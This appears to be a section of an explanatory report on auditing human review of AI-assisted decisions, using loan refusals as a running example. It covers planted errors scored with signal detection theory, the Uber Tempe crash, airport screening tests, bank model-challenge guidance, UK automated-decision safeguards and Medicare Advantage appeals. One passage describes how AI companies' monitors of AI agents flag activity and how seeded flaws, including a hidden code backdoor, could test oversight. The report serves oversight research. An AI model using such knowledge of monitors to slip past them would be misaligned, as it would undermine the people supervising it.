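A simulation of US food-benefit payments, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), illustrates the value of reviewing cases that nobody has flagged. When people checked only the cases an AI system had flagged, 21 jurisdictions reached the study's target if the system caught every error it could in principle detect, but only 17 did if it caught 60% of them. When people also carried out ordinary reviews, the same drop in detection reduced the number only from 27 to 25.

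*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes something similar for companies that use AI in their own AI research. They would examine randomly selected outputs and record any defects, their severity, whether a person had reviewed the output, and whether AI had helped with the review. A company could then compare reviewed and unreviewed outputs, although the comparison would be unfair if people mostly reviewed the difficult ones.

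Sampling of this kind tests the lender's ordinary review but can't replace it where the law requires a person to be involved in every decision. This is why the UK regulator does not accept occasional spot checks.

### The footage Uber seldom watched

Sampling is also one of the few ways to get evidence of whether a person monitoring a system live is paying attention, because their attention usually leaves no trace in what the system does. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the operator had been streaming a video on her phone for the entire trip and had spent nearly a third of the time looking down.

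Uber's test cars had cameras that filmed the operators. Uber told investigators that managers reviewed the videos at random to check that operators followed company policy. But it could not document how often they did so, and it said the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

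Her other records looked good. She had completed three weeks of training and later refresher classes, had no disciplinary history, and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Since her training, she had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself.

A check that depends on reports works only if someone is there to make them. About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which removed the colleague most likely to notice an operator using a phone. Random checks would have mattered more after that change.

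Uber also kept records only of the checks that found a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy, then retrained nine and dismissed nine. These records don't show how common phone use was, because 18 offenders in 20 videos would be a much higher rate than 18 in 2,000. The lender should record every re-review, including those that found nothing wrong.

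The NTSB concluded that Uber could monitor its operators' behaviour after the fact but rarely did. In its view, regular review could have uncovered phone use and helped managers coach operators to stay attentive. An outside review that Uber commissioned after the crash recommended periodic, unannounced checks. When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car again. It also installed cameras that, when an operator looked away for several seconds, alerted the operator and sent a report to the supervisor.

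### Planting known errors

A re-review counts the errors that remain after both the AI system and the reviewer have handled a case, so a good result may be due to either. If the system is right 99.5% of the time, a reviewer who confirms every case without reading it will leave only one error in 200 cases on average. A sample of 300 would contain no errors more than one time in five. To test the reviewer separately, the lender has to plant errors for her to catch.

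The lender could invent an applicant with sound finances and a refusal based on a plausible mistake, such as treating parental-leave pay as permanent income. It would put the refusal in the ordinary queue, and a reviewer who confirmed it would have missed the planted error. The lender also needs some refusals that independent people have already found justified, to see how often reviewers wrongly overturn them.

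The test produces a hit rate, H, for the planted errors and a false-alarm rate, F, for the sound cases. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, turns the two rates into a measure of *sensitivity*, d′, and a measure called the *criterion*, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that has a proportion p of the area to its left. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

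Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from sound ones. It is zero if she rejects both equally often, as she would by tossing a coin. The criterion, c, is how much evidence of error she needs before she rejects an output. She leans towards accepting if c is positive and towards rejecting if it is negative.

Suppose a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted errors and wrongly rejects 20 of 200 sound cases. H is 60% and F is 10%, so:

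- z(H) = 0.25 and z(F) = −1.28;
- d′ = 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53;
- c = −½(0.25 − 1.28) = 0.51, after rounding.

She can tell wrong refusals from sound ones fairly well, but she leans towards accepting what the system recommends. If she became readier to reject, so that c fell to zero while d′ stayed the same, she would catch about 78% of the wrong refusals and mistakenly reject about 22% of the sound ones. Her hit rate would be much higher, but she would be no better at telling the two apart.

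These figures are imprecise. The 95% interval for her hit rate runs from about 50% to 69%, and for d′ from about 1.2 to 1.9. If the lender split the 100 planted errors evenly among its five reviewers, a reviewer who caught 12 of her 20 would have an interval from about 39% to 78%, far too wide to rank her against her colleagues. The formulas also fail if someone catches everything, because z(100%) is infinite. Researchers usually deal with this by adding 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of cases before calculating each rate.

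The experts in the *EduPanel* study caught 44% of the planted errors and had a false-alarm rate of 10%. That gives a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72, so they were somewhat less sensitive than the loan reviewer and more inclined to accept. In Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, an AI recommendation lowered people's standard of evidence, measured by c, by 0.19, or by 0.34 if it came with an explanation. It did not significantly change d′.

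### Why the override rate proves little

Suppose 5% of the lender's 10,000 refusals are wrong, and the reviewer in the example does as well on real errors as on planted ones. She overrides 60% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the sound ones:

(0.05 × 0.60) + (0.95 × 0.10) = 0.125

Her override rate is 12.5%. A colleague who rejected 12.5% of cases at random, without reading them, would have the same rate but a d′ of zero.

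| Out of 10,000 refusals, 500 of them wrong | Reviewer in the example | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals overridden | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Wrong refusals caught | 300 | about 62 |
| Wrong refusals missed | 200 | about 438 |
| Sound refusals overridden | 950 | about 1,188 |

A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell a careful reviewer from one who overrode decisions at random just as often. If she set a quota for overrides to prove that her staff were thinking for themselves, the random reviewer could meet it with no effort, but the careful reviewer might have to overturn sound decisions to reach it, particularly if the system improved.

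The table also shows that the better reviewer raised the number of mistakes from 500 to 1,150, because she missed 200 of the system's mistakes and added 950 of her own. Her review could still be worthwhile, but only if wrongly refusing a loan does more than about three times as much harm as wrongly granting one. Gaube and colleagues address this problem in their most demanding standard for oversight, under which people correct wrong outputs and trust sound ones, and so also reduce the risks that human intervention introduces. A lender that tested only for missed errors would not detect the mistakes its reviewer added.

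### What airports have learned

Airport security staff already work with planted errors. Guns and bombs in passengers' bags are extremely rare, and people are more likely to miss things that seldom appear. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener spots the weapon, the software shows a message that it was a test.

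Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that at many airports under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate on false threats falls below a minimum must take more training and pass a test before they return to work. At the European airport they studied, screeners caught 88% of the false threats on average.

That probably overstates how many real weapons they would catch. The researchers had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, and the ratings suggested that 34% of such images were unrealistic. Some showed a bomb at an odd angle or a gun that seemed to pass through another object. In others, the weapon was somewhere no terrorist would put it, such as on top of a small purse. Of the images with loose items in a tray, 65% were unrealistic, compared with only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

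The hit rate is still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on planted images also do better on a separate certification test. A lender might likewise be able to use planted errors to test whether a new screen layout helps its reviewers, without claiming that they catch exactly 60% of real mistakes.

#### Do planted errors improve the review itself?

Planted errors may help reviewers find real ones, because they make errors less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find target letters among similar ones on a screen. In the real trials, only one screen in ten contained a target. In the fourth experiment, students found 68.7% of these targets without planted trials and 74.4% with them, and false alarms stayed below 2%.

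Most of the gain came from targets that resembled the planted ones. One of the two target letters appeared in 80% of the planted trials. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance. A lender that planted only parental-leave errors might therefore teach its reviewers to look for those errors but do little to help them catch others.

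Planted trials helped students even without feedback. But students who received feedback found more targets overall, and only they improved on the rarely planted letter. The lender should therefore tell reviewers promptly about planted errors they miss.

Spotting letters is much simpler than reading a loan file, and a sixth of the trials in the planted condition were plants, far more than most workplaces would accept. The airport evidence is more realistic. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that had adopted the system detected more threats than those that hadn't, and screeners found the work more engaging. However, the system's performance data are classified, so outsiders can't examine them closely.

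If planting errors does change how people work, the hit rate from a month with planted errors may overstate how well reviewers catch errors in months without them. A lender that wants to rely on the result should plant a few errors throughout the year instead of running one large test each spring.

#### Testing the reviewers at AI companies

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, want leading AI developers to run similar tests on the staff who oversee AI agents. They point out that US clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the tester knows but the laboratory staff do not. Apollo Research, where they work, has already tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors in this way, but they know of no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

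They would place the flaws throughout the agents' activity, not just in the reviewers' queue, and count how many got past both the monitors and the people. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records a week and people review about 50 of them, so a flaw placed among all the agents' work would mostly test whether it ever reached a person. Placing it directly in front of a reviewer would test her attention instead.

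They also propose giving senior staff flawed proposals from AI agents, for decisions the company has reserved for people, and reporting how many the staff reject. Such decisions might include whether to deploy a new model. A low rejection rate would suggest that staff were rubber-stamping the agents' proposals.

### How these tests can mislead

Whoever chooses the planted errors can strongly affect the result. The *EduPanel* study changed an AI system's scores on a five-point scale, and experts caught 29% of the two-point changes but 55% of the four-point ones. A lender could therefore raise its reviewers' hit rate by planting errors that are easier to spot. The lender should base planted errors on those that earlier re-reviews and complaints uncovered, and have someone outside the reviewing team choose them.

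Planted errors should include missing information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewing tools. The best tool caught 71, and all the tools together caught 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, with information removed and nothing false put in its place. Litvak tested software, not people, but a lender that plants only wrong figures will not learn whether its staff notice a missing payslip.

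**Reviewers may learn to recognise planted cases.** Invented applications might have numbers out of sequence, or always arrive on a Monday morning. Reviewers also warn each other about cases they have seen, so the lender has to retire old ones and vary the rest. Staff should know that planted cases exist, but not which ones they are. Even then, Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate real performance, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

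A reviewer can also catch a planted error without doing the work. In a study of AI checkers, Chen and colleagues separately counted "right-reason" hits, in which the checker identified the requirement the recommendation had broken. The lender could do the same by asking reviewers why they overrode a refusal. That would expose someone who overrode refusals at random, but not someone who had pasted the file into a chatbot.

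*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem in tests of how well people work with AI. It recommends measuring beforehand what someone would score with the best low-effort strategy, and measuring again whenever the AI model changes. If a chatbot alone catches 80 of the lender's 100 planted errors, a reviewer's hit rate of 80% is no evidence that she read the files.

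**Some cases have no agreed right answer.** The *EduPanel* experts agreed with one another only moderately before they saw the AI system's scores, at 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers discarded 8 of their 34 planted errors because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the mistake required knowledge from outside the video. Planting only clear errors avoids this problem but leaves out the borderline cases, where a person's judgement matters most.

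Re-review can cover those cases if the lender knows how often competent people disagree. The lender could measure this by having two specialists independently decide the same borderline files. If they disagree on 8% of the files, a reviewer who disagrees with one of them on 9% is doing about as well as anyone could expect, and it would be unfair to count the whole 9% as her errors.

**A planted case can do harm if it takes effect.** An invented loan applicant is fairly safe if the lender's software blocks any letter or payment. Altering a real applicant's file is unsafe, because a reviewer who missed the error would refuse a loan to someone who should have had it. Pistillo and colleagues give, as one example, a code change with a hidden backdoor, which could end up in a working product. Whoever runs the test needs a list of every planted case, a way to block each one, and a final check that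 none is left.

For some live systems, no such safeguard would be enough. Nobody should steer a test car towards a pedestrian to see whether the operator brakes. Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, and a company could also test operators that way. But an operator on a closed course knows to expect something. The company has to look at the footage to learn whether she watches the road on an ordinary night, after dozens of uneventful trips.

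## What would show that a challenge to an AI output is taken seriously?

Planted errors can show whether a reviewer notices a mistake, but not what happens after she reports it. She might tell her team leader that the lender's system keeps misreading parental-leave pay, or a refused applicant might make the same complaint. A challenge process lets either of them dispute an output and have it reconsidered, but a lender can create one on paper with just a policy and an email address.

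The evidence needed to show that someone acts on a challenge depends on who makes the challenge. Reviewers, risk teams and whistleblowers can see how the system behaves, but may fear losing their jobs if they object. The applicant doesn't face that risk, but usually sees only a letter.

### Effective challenge in banks

US bank supervisors have a standard for criticism from inside, which they call "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) told banks to have objective, informed people look for the limits of their statistical models and get them changed where necessary. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.) It made effective challenge depend on three things:

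- **incentives**, which are stronger if the challengers work separately from the developers, and if pay and workplace culture reward criticism;
- **competence**, meaning the technical knowledge to analyse the model;
- **influence**, meaning enough authority, stature and support from senior managers to make sure that somebody deals with the problem.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced that version. Challengers now need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence" to bring about change. This is much the same test, but the new guidance omits the advice on challengers' pay and appraisals.

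Banks can also ignore the new guidance more easily, because supervisors will not criticise them merely for departing from it. Supervisors expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, although KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information about both. If the lender were a large US bank, the guidance would cover a conventional model that scores loan applications, but not a language model that summarises the files for reviewers.

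Effective challenge mainly concerns people who test a whole model, but a reviewer who disputes a single refusal needs the same incentives and influence. A bonus for speed weakens her incentive to object, and she has no influence if her team leader quietly undoes her reversals.

The 2011 text is still the better guide to evidence, and it describes evidence that an organisation chart can't provide. The agencies wrote that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes", and that a bank might demonstrate influence by "a pattern of actual instances" in which it had changed a model because of the challengers' work.

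The agencies also warned that people who use a model are less likely to challenge results that benefit them. A sales team that earns commission on each loan will complain about refusals, but probably not about loans the lender should not have granted. Even a long record of objections might therefore cover only one type of error.

They also treated overrides as evidence about the model. A bank should record why its staff overrode the model and track how those decisions turned out. If overrides are frequent, or consistently improve the results, the model often needs revision. For example, the bank could follow the loans that reviewers granted against the system's advice. If those borrowers repay as reliably as others, the reviewers had good grounds to object, and someone should have asked why the system would have refused the loans.

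### Objections, answers and what happened to the objector

For each internal objection, the lender should be able to show what the person said, who answered and when, what reasons they gave, and what changed. The person who answers should be someone who could uphold the objection without admitting their own mistake.

Rejected objections can also be good evidence. A reply such as "We checked 40 similar files and the system had used the right income in all of them" shows that somebody looked into the complaint, whereas "noted" does not. Reviewers should be able to enter objections themselves, because a team leader who controls the register can leave out the awkward ones. An objection on file with no response may only prove that the lender knew about the problem, as with the company secretary's warning at Ultra.

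An empty register is ambiguous, but the lender can compare it with the overrides. If reviewers reversed 60 refusals last month because of parental-leave pay and none of them reported the pattern, they either didn't know about the register or didn't think it was worth using.

The lender also has to show that people who objected did not suffer for it, and a policy against retaliation is not enough to show this. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2831* (2024), which covers companies such as Uber that organise work through an app, at least makes protection a legal duty. It requires that people who oversee the automated systems have the authority to override decisions, and it protects them from dismissal, discipline and "other adverse treatment" for doing their job. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

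If a worker establishes facts suggesting that they were dismissed for using their own rights under the directive, for example by asking for a review, the company generally has to prove that it had a different reason. The directive does not expressly extend this rule to the overseers.

A reviewer who overrides the system can keep her job and still be penalised in other ways, so the lender should also compare the pay, appraisals, shifts and promotions of reviewers who override often with those of reviewers who rarely do. With only five reviewers, the lender can learn very little from statistics, so someone from outside the team will have to read the appraisals.

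A lender can also penalise objections without meaning to. Suppose a reviewer needs 4 minutes to confirm a refusal and 12 to reverse one, because a reversal needs a fuller explanation. In a seven-hour day, a reviewer who confirms every refusal can finish 105 cases. One who reverses a tenth of them averages 4.8 minutes per case and finishes about 87. If the bonus starts at 100 cases, only the first reviewer gets it. The team will soon learn that reversing refusals can lose them the bonus, even if no manager retaliates.

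A whistleblower needs a way to report that bypasses the managers she is complaining about, which Skansen lacked. If she gives her name, someone should check a year later whether she still has her job and how her pay compares with her colleagues'. If she reports anonymously, the lender can show how it investigated her report but not how it treated her.

### What article 22C gives the person affected

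Article 22C of the UK GDPR sets out safeguards for people who receive a significant decision that is solely automated under article 22A. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, an article from the law firm Burges Salmon. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of the regulator's draft guidance, explains the four safeguards:

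- **Information.** The organisation must explain the particular decision, not just how the system works in general. For a loan, the applicant might need to know what data the system used, what period it covered and which risk factors it found.
- **Representations.** The person must be able to give their view of the decision and supply anything the organisation missed.
- **Human intervention.** The person can ask for someone to review the decision, and that reviewer must be able to change it.
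- **Contesting the decision.** The organisation must provide a way to challenge or appeal the decision, and must make clear how to use it.

An applicant may use the last three at once in a single letter. The lender must act on it within a month, or within three if the request is complex or the applicant has made several. If the lender needs the longer period, it must explain the delay within the first month.

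The ICO's criteria for the person who reconsiders a decision are close to its criteria for meaningful human involvement, and the organisation should again record how that person did the review. The reviewer should also have all the data and original facts the system used, and consider any new evidence from the applicant. If the applicant sends a payslip and the reply only repeats the first refusal, the reply suggests that nobody reconsidered the case. Spot checks do not count as human intervention, because the applicant must be able to start the intervention.

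Article 22C does not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the original decision, so an applicant has no right under it to a second look at a refusal that a reviewer considered properly. A lender with genuine human review should still offer one, because careful reviewers make mistakes and appeals are an easy way to find them.

The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May, but *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" on 13 November.

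### Why few appeals can mean two different things

An organisation may receive few appeals because it made good decisions or because it made the appeal route hard to find. Suppose two lenders each refuse 10,000 applicants and always decide appeals correctly.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of wrongly refused applicants who appeal | 50% | 5% |
| Appeals that succeed | 50 | 50 |
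| Appeals that fail | 10 | 10 |
| Filing rate (appeals ÷ refusals) | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Reversal rate (successful appeals ÷ appeals) | 83% | 83% |
| Wrong refusals that nobody corrects | 50 | 950 |

The two lenders would publish identical appeal figures, although one leaves 19 times as many mistakes uncorrected. To tell them apart, someone has to re-decide a random sample of the *unappealed* refusals. In a sample of 300, an accurate checker would expect to find one or two mistakes at Lender A and about 29 at Lender B. Asking some refused applicants whether they knew they could appeal would also help.

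### Nursing care in Medicare Advantage

Appeals against US health insurers show the problem on a large scale. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide government-funded cover, mostly to older people, and often require approval before treatment. The inspector general of the US health department examined requests for short stays in skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after leaving hospital. The review covered 19 insurers with about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care.

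According to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the insurers denied 12% of prior authorization requests in June 2024. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed. The figures cover all denials, whether or not software helped to make them.

So out of every 1,000 denials, patients and providers appealed 180, and the insurers reversed 171. If we count those reversals as errors, the insurers got between about 17% and 99% of their denials wrong, depending on how many of the 820 denials that nobody appealed were correct. The appeal figures can't narrow that range, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. The inspector general concluded that the insurers had initially refused some patients necessary care, and was also concerned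 about the denials that nobody had appealed.

The 95% reversal rate is good evidence that the appeals were real, since an insurer that rubber-stamped its own denials would not reverse nearly all of them. It also suggests that something went badly wrong in the first review. Both can be true because each stage may involve different people or procedures. naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth Group, handled half of the requests, and the insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own appealed denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

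Some of these reversals may have happened because the original request lacked the necessary documents, as KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) points out. The first reviewer could then have made a reasonable decision on an incomplete file. An organisation should therefore record whether each reversal relied on new evidence. If most did, it may need to improve its application form more than its reviewers.

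A lower reversal rate isn't necessarily better. For the same type of insurer, the AHA, which represents US hospitals, reports reversal rates of 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. The first decisions may have been sounder there, or the people hearing the appeals may have been less willing to disagree with them. Only an independent check of the cases could show which.

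### The other figures to ask for

KFF found that the filing rate for appeals ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS in 2024. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may settle some disagreements before anyone files an appeal. A low filing rate could therefore reflect early settlement, as well as good decisions or people not knowing how to appeal.

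Organisations should publish counts as well as percentages. Under a newer US reporting rule, an insurer can state that it reversed 0% of its denials on appeal without revealing whether it rejected every appeal or received none, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

**Time taken** affects how much a successful appeal helps. The Medicare Rights Center reports that people appealing nursing-facility denials waited around six days for a decision, and 17% waited ten days or more. Six days would be quick for a loan appeal, but it is a long wait for a patient who is ready to leave hospital and has nowhere to go. Because an average can hide the worst delays, the figures should include the slowest cases, as well as people who withdrew, since some may have given up waiting.

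**Who decided** the appeal matters because people may be reluctant to admit their own mistakes. The lender should record what share of appeals went to someone who had no part in the first decision, and compare how often those reviewers and the original decision-makers reverse refusals. If reviewers reverse 5% of their own refusals but 30% of their colleagues' in similar cases, the lender should stop assigning them appeals against their own decisions. A different reviewer may still follow the first decision if she reads it before the file, or if both reviewers report to the same manager.

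The prospect of outside review can make the first appeal more careful. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. KFF's analysis also covered Medicaid managed care, which mainly serves people on low incomes, and the federal insurance marketplace, neither of which has this automatic step. KFF found that in 2025 insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplace. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review may help explain the difference, because it gives insurers a reason to examine their denials closely. This explanation is plausible, but the markets differ in many other ways and the effect of outside review has not been measured.

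### Tracing a challenge to a change

A reversal helps the person who appealed, but the strongest sign of a real challenge process is that the challenge also leads to a change in the system, or in how people review its outputs, so that the next applicant doesn't have to complain.

Reversing denials on appeal doesn't always lead insurers to correct their first reviews. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed denials every year from 2019 to 2024, across all the services KFF examined. If they had been using the appeals to correct their first reviews, the rate would probably have fallen. The mix of requests and appellants changed over those years, so the steady rate doesn't prove that the insurers learned nothing. But in 2026 the inspector general was still recommending that the government address breakdowns in the first review of nursing-facility requests.

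The European Union's directive on app-based work requires this kind of learning. If a decision infringes a worker's rights, the company must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. It must also take the steps needed to avoid such decisions in future, which may mean modifying the system or no longer using it. The ICO's draft only suggests that organisations monitor the results of human reviews, because frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system.

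At the lender, the records of a successful challenge might run like this:

1. On 4 March, an applicant complains and encloses payslips from before and after her parental leave.
2. On 11 March, a reviewer who had no part in the refusal reverses it. She writes that the system treated leave pay as permanent income.
3. On 12 March, she reports the fault to the team that runs the system and quotes the complaint number.
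4. On 2 April, after testing the correction on old applications, the team releases version 4.3. The release note describes the fault and quotes the same number.
5. In May, a credit specialist decides 100 refusals of recent parents again. She finds one mistake, where an earlier sample of the same size contained ten.

If the true error rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a difference that large only about one time in a hundred. The May sample is much better evidence than a fall in complaints, because the lender could also reduce complaints by making the appeal route harder to find.

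An auditor should follow such records in both directions. She can take a sample of successful complaints and find those that led only to an apology. She can also take the list of system changes and check whether a complaint caused each one. For example, a complaint made in March did not cause a correction that the team had already scheduled in January.

Sometimes the lender can't change the system because it belongs to a vendor. It can still report the fault and change its own review, for example by sending every application that mentions parental leave to a person who doesn't see the system's recommendation. The records should then show when the new instruction was given and that reviewers followed it.

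Correcting the system does not help people it has already refused. The earlier sample suggested that the lender had wrongly refused about 50 recent parents in one month, most of whom probably never complained. The lender knows what the fault was and still has the parents' applications, so its records should show whether anyone reopened them.
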